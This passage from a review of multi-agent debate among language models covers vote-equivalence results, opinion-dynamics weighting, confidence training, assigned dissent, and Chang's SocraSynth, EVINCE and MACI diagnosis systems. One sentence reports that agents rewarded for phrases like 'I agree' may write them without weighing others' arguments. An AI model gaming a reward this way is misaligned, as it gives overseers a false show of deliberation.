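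The two practical versions use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, it adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise writes a new one. Both raised Qwen's average to about 76.3%, well above ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate. That makes sense, because both rules mainly stop the agents from drifting away from the first vote.

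Choi and colleagues also tried a task without fixed answers, in which Qwen agents summarised 30 news articles and revised their summaries after reading one another's. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. The best agent scored 0.276 without debate and 0.269, 0.277 and 0.283 after one, two and three exchanges. Choi and colleagues suggest that their conclusion may therefore extend to open-ended writing.

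Thirty articles is a small sample, and shared words are a poor measure of whether a summary has become clearer or more accurate. The theorem is also hard to apply to writing. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a finite list of answers and agents that update by counting. Writing has no fixed list of alternatives or simple right answer, and its quality can improve by degrees. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping texts with similar meanings and counting the groups, but this would treat a better-written version of the same summary as no change.

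### Debate as a weighted average

Counting gives every peer the same influence. Bause and colleagues use a model from sociology that lets influence vary. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, describes how people in a group change their opinions while remaining attached to their original ones. In a debate among language models, an agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible answer. After each round, this becomes

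next belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ)α × current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × average of the others' beliefs

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's stubbornness, or the weight it gives its first belief. α sets how much of the rest comes from its current belief, and what remains comes from a weighted average of its peers' beliefs, so some peers can influence the agent more than others.

For example, agent A starts out 90% sure of the right answer and agent B 30% sure. Both have a γ of 0.2 and an α of 0.5. After one round A is at 66% and B at 54%, and further rounds change nothing. Their average is still 60%, so each agent's first belief counts for half. If A has a γ of 0.8 instead, A settles at 87.6% and B at 68.4%. Their average is now 78%, so A's first belief counts for 80% of it. If B has the γ of 0.8 and A has 0.2, the average falls to 42%. In both of these cases the more stubborn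 agent has more influence on the average, and the formula has no term for whether that agent is right.

As long as the agents are attached enough to their first beliefs for the process to settle, the result is a weighted average of those beliefs. If γ, α and the weights between agents are the same for every question, so are the weights in the final average. The debate is then an elaborate way of computing a fixed ensemble, whose members carry the same weight on every question. But if an agent stays close to its first belief on chemistry questions and moves away from it easily on law questions, its weight depends on the question. The debate then works like a mixture of experts, but without a trained gate.

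### When unequal influence helps

The condition from the previous section also applies to debate. Question-dependent weights beat fixed ones if the gain from trusting better agents exceeds the loss of spread among the agents' beliefs. A debate can also do worse than its best agent. It beats that agent only if the gain from using different specialists, plus the remaining spread, exceeds the loss from sometimes trusting the wrong specialist.

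Bause and colleagues work through a case with ideal specialists. Suppose there are three, each responsible for a third of the questions, and every question has four options. A specialist assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer in its own field and 0.25 to every option elsewhere, which is a uniform guess. The Brier loss measures how far these probabilities are from the truth by adding up the squared differences from 1 for the right answer and from 0 for each of the others, so lower is better.

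On any question, the specialist in the field has a loss of 0.013 and the other two have losses of 0.75. The plain average of the three gives the right answer a probability of 0.467 and has a loss of 0.379. A router that picks one specialist per question has a loss of 0.013 when it picks the right one and 0.75 when it doesn't, so it beats the average if it picks the wrong specialist on fewer than about 49.7% of questions.

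This apparently generous margin depends on the choice of measure. The average ranks the right answer first on every question, with 0.467 against 0.178 for each wrong option, so its top answer is always right. A router that errs on 40% of questions has a Brier loss of 0.308, which is better than the average's. But when it errs, it relies on an agent that rates all four options equally and can only guess, so its accuracy would be 70%, compared with 100% for the average.

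Routing has a clearer advantage if the agents outside their field share a mistaken belief. Suppose the specialist again puts 0.9 on the right answer, but the other two each put 0.1 on it and 0.7 on the same wrong option. The average is now 0.37 for the right answer and 0.48 for the wrong one, so averaging gets the question wrong. A debate in which the most confident agent prevails gets it right. But if the most confident agent is mistaken, the same rule lets it overrule two better agents.

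### Who gains influence

Bause and colleagues tested these ideas with GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B. Five copies of a model debated for five rounds, and each copy read what all the others wrote. In some runs the copies had identical instructions, and in others they had different roles, fields of expertise or writing styles. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard general test; BBQ, a test of social bias; and the common-sense test that Choi and colleagues also used. They compared debate with the plain average of the copies' first beliefs and with the best fixed weights they could find.

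The clearest gains were on MMLU-Pro, where debate beat the plain average in all 12 combinations of model and instructions. It beat the fixed weights in 11. With identical instructions the results were:

| MMLU-Pro | Plain average | Fixed weights | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 80.4% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.9% | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.5% | 69.4% | 71.2% |

Many of these differences are within the margins of error, though their consistency makes it unlikely that chance explains all of them. There was no such pattern on common sense, where debate beat the plain average in five combinations, lost in six and tied in one. The gains on MMLU-Pro may also have come from the extra chances debating agents had to think about each question, rather than from the exchange of arguments, because the experiment did not include agents that reconsidered their answers alone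 for as many rounds.

The Friedkin-Johnsen equation matched the recorded beliefs closely, and the best-fitting values of γ, α and the weights differed from question to question. Bause and colleagues take this as evidence that debate works as a mixture of experts. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because each fit uses only a few rounds of one debate and has many adjustable numbers, so the fitted values would vary somewhat even if the agents behaved the same way every time. The equation also may not suit every language model. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found a good fit for most of the models it tried, including DeepSeek V3, but a poor one for Mistral Large.

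Confidence was the best predictor of influence. Bause and colleagues measured it by how concentrated an agent's first belief was on one answer. An agent's lead over the second most confident agent mattered more than its absolute confidence. A statistical model that used confidence, agreement with the group and a few other features identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Agents' roles, which included a doctor, a mathematician and a "careless student", also affected their influence. Bause and colleagues suspect that some roles sound more confident to the other agents.

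Stubborn agents were also the most influential. This follows partly from the formula, since the example of A and B shows that a higher γ gives an agent more weight whatever its answer. More worryingly, influence was linked more strongly to stubbornness than to competence, meaning the probability an agent first gave to the right answer. Confident agents tended to be more competent in these tests, so the more competent agents often had more influence, but no step in the debate guaranteed this.

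### Equal and unequal influence

The two accounts are similar because counting is a way of averaging. When an agent with a total count of 5 reads five answers, its new belief is the average of its old belief and the share of those answers that were right. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a count-based update in which old evidence gradually fades has exactly the form of a Friedkin-Johnsen step. The important difference is that Choi and colleagues give every answer the same weight, while Bause and colleagues let the weights vary.

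In the example of the expert and the four novices, the group's average belief in the right answer stayed at 42% when the agents counted all answers equally. If all five agents count the expert's answer four times, the expected average rises to 50% after one exchange. If they count one novice's answer four times instead, it falls to 40%. An exchange is therefore expected to help only if more competent agents have more influence, and it does harm if the influence goes to agents who are confident without being competent.

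In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this within Choi and colleagues' model. In the proof, agents attach a confidence score to each answer and give confident answers more weight. If confident answers are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. The proof depends on that link between confidence and accuracy, which language models often lack, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence more accurately and to take other agents' confidence into account.

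On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the training had not covered, the trained Llama agents scored 35.2%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary debate and 29.0% for a vote. Qwen's gain was smaller, from 33.5% with a vote to 35.0%. Training the agents only to pick the best answer from a group, without the reward for accurate confidence, did nearly as well in some cases. When the debates started from a deliberately varied set of answers, Llama scored 35.0% on GPQA with this simpler training and 35.2% with the full version. Under the same conditions, Qwen scored 89.3% on grade-school maths with the simpler training and 93.2% with the full version. Accurate confidence seems to help, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from it.

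Debate passes on agents' reasoning as well as their answers and confidence. In *Debate or Vote*, the reasoning matters only through the answer it leads to. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a second source of counts, an agent's private assessment of the arguments it has read. In the chest problem, an agent might check a peer's solution, notice that it subtracts 35 twice, and add to its own count for 595 even if most of the other agents had answered 560. Belief in the right answer rises if such checks favour the truth on average, and falls if they favour fluent but faulty arguments.

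Whether agents check well enough probably depends on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debates among copies of Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as the martingale theorem predicts and gained little over a vote. Under the same procedure, copies of Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger and newer model, stayed ahead of the vote in successive rounds. The theorem may therefore describe debate well only when agents can't judge one another's reasoning.

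### Answers that nobody began with

Both models leave out how an argument can produce something new. A weighted average can't give an answer more support than its strongest supporter gave it at the start. In the counting model, an agent may find a new answer by chance, but reading the others' answers doesn't make this more likely.

Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Bard debate how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if the computer restarts 40% of the way through, the restart takes 20 minutes, and the download has to begin again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes because it did not account for downloading the whole file again. Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's reply, ChatGPT added 40 minutes for the lost download, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full file. This gave the correct total of 160 minutes, which neither a vote nor an average of the two first answers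 could have produced.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, measured how often debate raises an agent's belief above the highest starting belief in the group, which averaging cannot do. Three agents diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms, and each could read one other agent's replies. In 77% of the debates among copies of Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's belief in the right diagnosis rose more than ten percentage points above the highest starting belief. This happened in 23% of debates with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. In one case, belief in a correct diagnosis of COVID rose from 60% to 93%.

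One suggested explanation is that each agent is drawn towards a hidden belief that its first answer doesn't fully express. It predicted new debates reasonably well only for Llama, and the study covered just ten cases. Going beyond the opening beliefs also did not go with better results, since Llama's groups ended on the right diagnosis 43% of the time and the other two models' groups 57%.

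## Firm initial stances

A debate can test an answer only while at least one agent still defends it. Suppose two of five agents solve the chest problem correctly and the other three subtract the 35 twice. If the two switch to the majority's total as soon as they read it, the correct solution disappears before any agent has compared it with the faulty one. Agents with firm opening positions would keep both answers in the debate longer, and each side would have to find reasons that the other could check. But stubborn agents gain influence even when they are wrong, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

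### Four sources of firmness

An agent may hold on to an answer because it worked it out itself. The prompt may instead assign it a position to defend, or tell it to disagree with whatever the other side has written. An agent may also state high confidence, which can make other agents take its answer more seriously.

These kinds of firmness carry different amounts of information. If an agent calculates 595, reads an argument for 560 and still answers 595, that is some evidence for 595, because an agent should be less likely to abandon a sound solution than a faulty one. High stated confidence is evidence only if the agent's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. An assigned position is no evidence, since the agent would have defended 560 just as firmly if the prompt had assigned it that answer. An instruction to disagree makes an agent less likely to accept its opponent's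 answer, which is useful mainly when that answer is wrong.

Du and colleagues noticed that when several copies of ChatGPT all gave the same fact, it was very hard to talk one of them out of it, but copies that gave different facts quickly changed their answers during debate. The copies that disagreed still rated their confidence as high when asked directly. Du and colleagues suggest that ease of persuasion might therefore measure confidence better than a model's own rating. This measure would still miss errors that all the copies share.

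### Telling one side to disagree

An early design instructed models to disagree. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, argued that a model reviewing its own work stops finding new ideas once it is confident, even if its answer is wrong. They called this "degeneration of thought". To demonstrate it, they ran five rounds each of self-review and debate, and marked by hand how often successive replies disagreed. Self-review produced little disagreement. The contrast with debate is less telling, because the debate prompts asked for disagreement.

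In this design, an affirmative side answers first. The negative side's prompt states that it disagrees, and it gives its own reasons and answer. A third model acts as judge and can end the debate after any round if it decides the right answer has emerged. Otherwise, it picks an answer after three rounds.

One of their debates shows how a poor objection can still help. Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3, and the question asks for her average speed. The affirmative side averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The negative side objected that the problem gives no distance, which is true but doesn't matter. The objection led the debaters to divide the total distance by the total time. For a hill of length d, this gives 2d / (d + d/3), or 1.5 metres per second whatever the length.

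Liang and colleagues tested the method on 200 arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answer is usually wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-review, 29.5% with a vote over several samples and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%. They also had models translate Chinese sentences containing ambiguous words, such as a verb that can mean "eat up" or "destroy". Professional translators rated GPT-3.5-Turbo's work 3.14 out of 5 without debate, 3.43 with self-review and 3.78 with debate. GPT-4 alone scored 3.41.

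Trick questions favour this design, because an agent told to reject the first answer starts with an advantage if that answer is wrong about three times in four. When GPT-4 filled all three roles, the judge chose the negative side 124 times and the affirmative side 67 times, with nine ties. But trick questions can't explain the whole gain, because debate also scored higher than a single chain of thought on ordinary grade-school maths (73.8% to 70.2%) and on questions about dates (65.2% to 56.4%). Liang and colleagues did not compare debate with a vote on these two tests.

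Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the two sides opposed each other, which they called the level of "tit for tat". Level 0 required the sides to agree on every point, and level 3 required them to disagree on every point. At level 2, the default, the sides were told that they didn't have to agree fully because the aim was to find the correct answer. Moderate opposition worked best on the ambiguous words. At level 3, the sides disagreed 98.8% of the time, and the researchers suspect that the debate became more about winning than about finding the truth.

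People often prefer moderate opposition because of this result, but it comes from one set of 200 sentences and four prompt wordings. The levels also do not form a clear scale, because level 1 asked for disagreement on most points, which sounds more hostile than level 2.

Other results in the same study suggest that having an opposing answer mattered more than persistent opposition. Most debates ended after one round, and forcing them to continue made the translations worse. Debate also changed answers much more than self-review did, scoring 49.7 compared with 19.3 on a measure of how far the second translation differed from the first. But it produced only somewhat fewer translations that defied common sense (24.8% compared with 29.0%).

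### Making agents slower to agree

Du and colleagues made agents firmer by changing the wording of a prompt, without assigning sides. In one version, they asked each agent for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents". In another, they told it to use those opinions "as additional advice". With the second wording, copies of ChatGPT relied more on their own solutions and took longer to agree, but more of their final answers were correct.

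Du and colleagues found that their agents were rather agreeable by default, and suggested that training on human feedback might be why. The firmer wording may simply have offset this tendency. A model that already defends its answers too strongly might need the opposite instruction.

### Confidence as a reason to stand firm

Another approach is to let agents see how confident the others are, so that they can resist hesitant objections and take confident ones seriously. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) tried this in *RECONCILE* with ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each agent gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and read those of the others in up to three rounds of discussion. To help it write more convincing explanations, each agent also saw four examples for each other agent in which a human explanation had corrected that agent's mistake. A vote weighted by adjusted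 confidence decided the final answer.

Chen and colleagues ran each test on 100 questions, at least three times. The debate column below gives the best result from debates among three copies of one model, with or without a judge.

| Test | Claude 2 alone | Vote over ChatGPT samples | Best debate among copies | ReConcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 73.7% | 73.3% | 71.3% | 79.0% |
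| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 66.7% | 70.9% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 79.3% | 80.7% | 83.0% | 85.3% |
| Algebra | 60.3% | 54.0% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Dates | 78.7% | 69.0% | 75.3% | 86.7% |

Confidence seems to have contributed little to these gains. On StrategyQA, replacing the confidence-weighted vote with a plain vote lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. Removing the worked examples lowered it by 4.5 points, and replacing the three different models with copies of ChatGPT lowered it by 6.8. Discussion appeared to help, since the weighted vote scored 74.3% before it and 79.0% after two rounds. But ReConcile's worked examples included human explanations that the other methods did not have.

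Zhu and colleagues trained agents to state their confidence more accurately. Each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the training converted this rating to a number w between 0 and 1. Part of the reward was proportional to log w if the answer was right and log(1 − w) if it was wrong. Exaggerating confidence lowers this part of the reward on average. For example, an agent that is right 60% of the time would average −0.67 on this scale by stating 0.6, and −0.98 by stating 0.9. Further training rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence.

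Zhu and colleagues also made the opening answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping five, with as many different answers as possible. This preserves rare answers but discards how common each answer was. If six of ten samples for the chest problem give 595 and the other four give four different wrong totals, the debate starts with one copy of each. 595 loses its lead, and the agents have to recover the right answer by judging the arguments.

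The two changes could be used separately or together. These are averages over six tests of maths, common sense, science and general knowledge, with five agents and five rounds:

| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Varied answers only | Trained confidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 70.3% | 74.9% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 70.8% |

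With both changes, debate beat the vote on every test, though sometimes by only 0.2 points. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the vote used untrained models and the training drew on questions from four of the six tests.

Varied openings raised the chance that at least one opening answer was right much more than they raised final accuracy. At least one of the five opening answers was right on 91.0% of questions for Qwen, up from 79.2% with ordinary sampling, and on 90.3% for Llama, up from 74.2%. These are gains of about 12 and 16 points, while average final accuracy rose by only 4.6 and 2.8 points over ordinary debate. In ordinary debates, variety among the first answers was only weakly correlated with improvement (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

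The training appears to have made agents firm in a more useful way. Starting from the same first answers, the trained Qwen agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones than untrained agents. During training, however, agents began to ignore one another and write only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". An agent trained this way may write such phrases without weighing the other agents' arguments.

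### Disagreement that changes few answers

What agents write about an argument can be very different from what they do with their own answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured the two separately in debates on 50 political and social opinion questions from international surveys, none of which had a correct answer. Each group had two or three agents, drawn from three OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol), Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. Some groups were all copies of Terra, and others mixed models.

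For each reply, Qian gave the agent a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The friendly instruction was to seek common ground, and the hostile one was to test each position hard and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10–19% under hostile ones. But 92.2–96.6% of agents' final choices were the same as their first.

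Part of this stability comes from the questions. For example, Terra and Inkling both started at "completely disagree" on whether university matters more for boys than for girls, so neither had much reason to switch. A further experiment addressed this by making one agent argue against the other's conclusion. The instruction was private, so the other agent had no indication that the opposition was assigned.

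Across 300 such cases, recipients changed their choice 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% when the same debates continued naturally. Some recipients did endorse their earlier reasoning less strongly after the opposition. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen3.8-27B rated its previous position at 6.76 after reading neutral filler text, 6.26 after a natural reply and 5.54 after forced opposition. Inkling's rating stayed close to 7 throughout.

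An agent's firmness seems to come largely from having already given an answer. Given only the question, Qwen3.8-27B assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it later held. With its own answer in the prompt, it assigned 93.0%. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Some of this increase may reflect useful reasoning, because the models reasoned before answering but not when Qian measured these probabilities. Even so, an agent sticking to its own answer is weaker evidence for that answer than it first appears.

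Agents did switch their choices when they conceded a point outright. GPT-5.6 agents always switched after reporting strong agreement with a peer that had just disagreed with them. In groups that mixed models from different developers, agents switched after such agreement 55% of the time. Qian's sample contained only 55 such replies. In one case, the peer had pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the other agent had overlooked.

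When agents are assigned to disagree, a more heated debate does not necessarily test the answers better. If both agents have the same prompt and similar knowledge, an agent told to disagree may raise objections that the other has already considered. Qian recommends giving agents different information or tools instead, but has not tested this. The results may not carry over to maths, where an agent can find a definite mistake in another's working.

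### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human groups by comparing devil's advocates, who argue against a group's preferred choice because they were assigned the role, with sincere dissenters, who believe the opposing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two such experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

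In the first experiment, groups of four communicated by computer about compensation for an injured person. Each participant favoured a low sum and read scripted messages from the others. In some groups, one person argued for a high sum, using the same arguments whether sincere or playing devil's advocate. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own position.

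Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The advocate's real view was unknown, known to be the opposite of the assigned one, or known to be the same. The groups discussed a management problem, and the dissenter or advocate made the same scripted arguments in each condition. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than the rest, including those whose devil's advocate was known to believe the assigned view. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part, since there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

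*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), a study of 201 employees and managers, found that groups whose members really preferred different options were less prone to seek only supporting information. Appointing a devil's advocate was less effective.

A devil's advocate can still help. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. So assigned opposition can be better than none and still worse than sincere dissent. Effort may also matter. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises investors who spend several days writing a case against a purchase they have already decided on, which she considers close to real dissent.

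Nemeth's findings apply only partly to language models. Her explanation depends on people knowing that the dissenter is playing a role, but Qian's recipients did not know this and still rarely changed their answers. Her experiments also gave every dissenter the same script, so they show how an audience reacts to sincerity but not whether a sincere dissenter would have found better arguments. That may be the more important question for language models, since an agent assigned to defend 560 has to invent reasons for a wrong answer, while an agent that calculated 595 can show its working.

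### Protecting right and wrong answers

A simple calculation shows what firmness can achieve in a single exchange. Let p be the share of agents that start with the right answer, a the share of wrong agents that the exchange corrects, and b the share of right agents that it misleads. If firmness multiplies both kinds of change by the same factor k, between 0 and 1, then

accuracy after the exchange = p + k[(1 − p)a − pb]

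Suppose 60 of 100 agents start out right, and an exchange corrects 30% of the wrong ones and misleads 10% of the right ones. Then 12 agents are corrected and 6 are misled, so 66 end up right. If every agent is half as likely to change its answer, 6 are corrected and 3 are misled, so only 63 end up right. If the exchange had instead corrected 10% and misled 20%, 52 agents would have ended up right, or 56 with the same added firmness. Uniform firmness reduces both the harm of a bad exchange and the benefit of a good one. It may help more over several rounds, as in Du and colleagues' experiments, because a right answer that survives the first round can still persuade others later.

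Firmness is more valuable when the more competent agents are the firmer ones. In the good exchange, if only the agents with right answers become half as likely to change them, the group gains 12 percentage points, loses 3 and ends at 69% accuracy. If only the agents with wrong answers become firmer, the group gains 6 points and loses 6, so accuracy stays at 60%.

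## Moving from opposition to conciliation

Firm positions keep rival answers in a debate, but the group eventually has to produce one answer. Stanford researcher Edward Chang has most fully planned how a debate moves from opposition to agreement. In his systems SocraSynth, EVINCE and MACI, two models first attack each other's answers and later write a conclusion together. SocraSynth lowers the level of conflict by a fixed formula. EVINCE lowers it when measurements suggest that the models have run out of new points, and MACI adds a separate control over the evidence they may cite.

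Chang has the models start with conflict because a model left to itself favours the most common continuation of a text, which in a diagnosis will often be a common disease. Telling it to oppose another model's answer should push it towards possibilities it would otherwise overlook. Chang (2024), in *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models*, adds that invented facts rarely repeat. If one model dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1921, the other can correct it to 1919, and the correction stays in the conversation for both to read. Once objections stop producing anything new, the models can drop the hostile tone and combine the points that survived.

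This works for random slips but not for mistakes that both models make. In *SocraSynth*, Chang (2024) considers it extremely unlikely that two agents will agree on a false premise. But Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong option, which suggests otherwise.

### A setting that falls each round

SocraSynth has a human moderator and two agents with opposed stances. The moderator sets the subject, and the agents agree on a list of subtopics before presenting their opening arguments. Their prompts include a contentiousness level, which starts at 0.9. Before each round of rebuttals, the system divides the level by 1.2, giving 0.75, then 0.63, then 0.52. The rebuttals end when the level falls to 0.1 or when the quality of the arguments drops. The level is about 0.101 after 12 divisions and 0.084 after 13, so there can be at most 12 rounds. The agents then write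 conciliatory closing remarks, which can include a joint proposal.

A routine called CRIT (Critical Inquisitive Template) scores the arguments. It prompts a language model to identify the main claim in a text and the reasons for it, then to rate how well each reason supports the claim and how credible its source is. The model also finds and rates opposing reasons. If a reason is a claim from another document, CRIT can examine that document the same way. CRIT then combines the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. Chang intends the score to measure reasonableness, not truth, so a false claim with plausible reasons can score well.

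Chang reports three very small experiments with SocraSynth. In the first, two GPT-4 agents debated whether to regulate the use of language models in academic research. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model scored both sides on five topics. All three scored the side that favoured regulation higher. When Chang swapped the roles of argument and counterargument, two still scored that side higher and the third gave a 38–38 tie, which Chang also counts as a win. The judges also rated the debate above a question-and-answer session with one model. But this was a single debate, and GPT-4, one of the judges, had also written the arguments.

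The second experiment drew on 4,921 patient records, but Chang describes only one case. GPT-4 diagnosed hepatitis and Google's Bard diagnosed jaundice. After two rounds, Bard changed its answer, describing jaundice as a symptom and hepatitis as its likely cause. With contentiousness set to 0.3, the two models then listed further questions and laboratory tests for the doctor. Hepatitis matched the recorded diagnosis, but GPT-4 had given that answer before the debate.

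The third experiment varied the setting. At 0.9, GPT-4 wrote that gene editing "should NOT be allowed", and at 0 it called gene editing a "groundbreaking advance". GPT-4 clearly responds to the setting, but its position changed as well as its tone, without any persuasion between the two answers.

### Deciding when to conciliate

EVINCE uses measurements to decide when the tone should change. Chang pairs two models of about equal ability, one that spreads its confidence over many answers and one that concentrates it on a few. Entropy measures this spread. Confidences of 40%, 30% and 30% have an entropy of 1.57 bits, while 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.57 bits. The high-entropy model should bring in alternatives, and the low-entropy model should keep the debate steady. Chang states as a theorem that this is the best way to pair models, but his main accuracy results compare pairs with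 single models, not with other kinds of pairs.

The first model gives its top diagnoses with confidence scores and reasons. The second reads them and replies with its own, and the two continue in turn. After each round, EVINCE checks three measures:

- the Wasserstein distance, or how much probability it would take, moved how far, to turn one model's prediction into the other's
- mutual information, or how much one prediction reveals about the other
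- the CRIT score of the arguments

The debate continues as long as the distance does not grow and the other two measures do not fall. Contentiousness starts at 0.9 and comes down as the measures level off. At the end, the models write a joint conclusion and list the missing information that could settle any remaining doubt. The final prediction is a weighted average,

P = (Ω₁P₁ + Ω₂P₂) / (Ω₁ + Ω₂)

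where P₁ and P₂ are the models' predictions and Ω₁ and Ω₂ are their CRIT scores.

CRIT can also reorder a single model's list. In Chang's example, a model gives three diseases confidence scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and CRIT rates the strength of the arguments for them at 50%, 100% and 50%. Multiplying each score by its rating gives 0.25, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing these by their total, 0.65, gives about 38%, 46% and 15%, so the second disease moves to the top.

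The change depends entirely on the ratings. The second disease overtakes the first only if its argument scores more than about 83%, because 0.3 × 0.83 is about 0.25. The method can therefore correct an overconfident model only if the judge rates sound arguments higher than ones that merely read well.

### Separate controls for evidence and tone

MACI is the most elaborate of the three systems. Chang and Chang (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* that controlling the tone is not enough, because agents can argue fiercely or politely from poor evidence. In MACI, a moderating program adds an argument to the shared record only if the passages it cites are relevant enough to the task and a panel of three judge models gives the argument a high enough CRIT score. The program measures relevance by comparing numerical representations of the texts. On scales that run up to 1, the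 thresholds start at 0.5 for relevance and 0.3 for the CRIT score.

The program also tracks the disagreement between the two predictions and the uncertainty of their weighted average. Whenever one of these stops falling, contentiousness drops by 0.2, usually going from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5 and then 0.3. The thresholds for new arguments rise when the uncertainty stops falling. The debate ends when both measures have levelled off for two rounds, the evidence is relevant enough, and the passages that both agents cite make up at least 30% of all those cited.

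Under this rule, a debate can end only after disagreement stops falling, but the models may still be far apart. MACI then returns a weighted average of their predictions.

### Results on medical diagnosis

Chang tested EVINCE on 4,921 patient records, only 304 of them distinct, apparently the same set he used for SocraSynth. Working alone, GPT-4 scored 82.8%, Gemini 80.3% and Claude 3 79.5%. GPT-4 paired with Claude 3 scored 87.5%, a gain over GPT-4 alone equivalent to about 14 distinct cases. Chang calls these figures accuracies, but the measure he describes gives partial credit, such as half a point when the right disease comes second on the list. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving the right disease up a list that already included it.

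Chang suggests that errors in the records could account for some of the remaining 12.5%, since studies put the US misdiagnosis rate at about 11%. But when the models had to choose from the 40 diseases in the data, they scored 95–97%. Much of the error in the main test probably came from models naming conditions not on the list.

EVINCE also doesn't compare debate with a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Two models produce many answers over several rounds of debate, but Chang compared them with a single answer. Even an average of the two opening predictions would have shown how much of the gain came from using two models and how much from the debate.

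Chang and Chang tested MACI against stronger competitors. They used 1,500 cases covering 30 diseases and let the models name any disease. Each debate paired two of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a method's confidence and how often it was right, so lower is better.

| Method | Right first diagnosis | Calibration error | Tokens |
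|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1% | 0.126 | 6,800 |
| Vote of 20 | 73.9% | 0.139 | 92,300 |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 74.7% | 0.147 | 128,600 |
| Debate with fixed opposition | 74.1% | 0.103 | 22,600 |
| MACI | 77.8% | 0.081 | 18,400 |
| MACI, always contentious | 73.9% | 0.112 | – |
| MACI, always mild | 71.8% | 0.099 | – |
| MACI, no test of evidence relevance | 72.6% | 0.121 | – |

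The two rows with a constant tone are the best evidence for Chang's idea because they change only the schedule. Constant contention lowered the score by 3.9 points, or about 58 cases, which is too many to attribute to chance. Constant mildness lowered it by 6.0 points and left the pair slightly below the best single model. However, Chang and Chang tuned the schedule on other cases of the same kind, which may have given it an advantage over the constant settings. Removing the test of evidence relevance lowered the score by 5.2 points, so controlling the evidence mattered about as much as controlling the tone.

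MACI also beat a vote that used five times as many tokens. But MACI relied on retrieved passages and a panel of judges, and the token counts may leave out those used by the judges. Chang and Chang argue that voting fails here because models rarely agree when there are more than 100 possible diagnoses. However, a right answer can win a vote without a majority, so a likelier problem is that the program counting votes may not recognise two wordings as the same disease. For questions with five or fewer options, Chang and Chang expect a majority vote to be good enough.

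The paper's figures are not fully consistent. Its main comparison puts the best single model at 72.1%, but another table gives GPT-4o 73.4% on the same 1,500 cases. The headline result of 77.8% therefore leads the best single model by either 5.7 or 4.4 points, depending on which figure is used. The second table also gives 78.6% for GPT-4o with Claude, 75.1% for GPT-4o with Gemini and 74.5% for Claude with Gemini. The headline result matches none of these, nor their average of 76.1%. GPT-4o gained 5.2 points from working with Claude but only 1.7 from working with Gemini, so the choice of partner seems to matter a good deal.

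### Agreement on instruction

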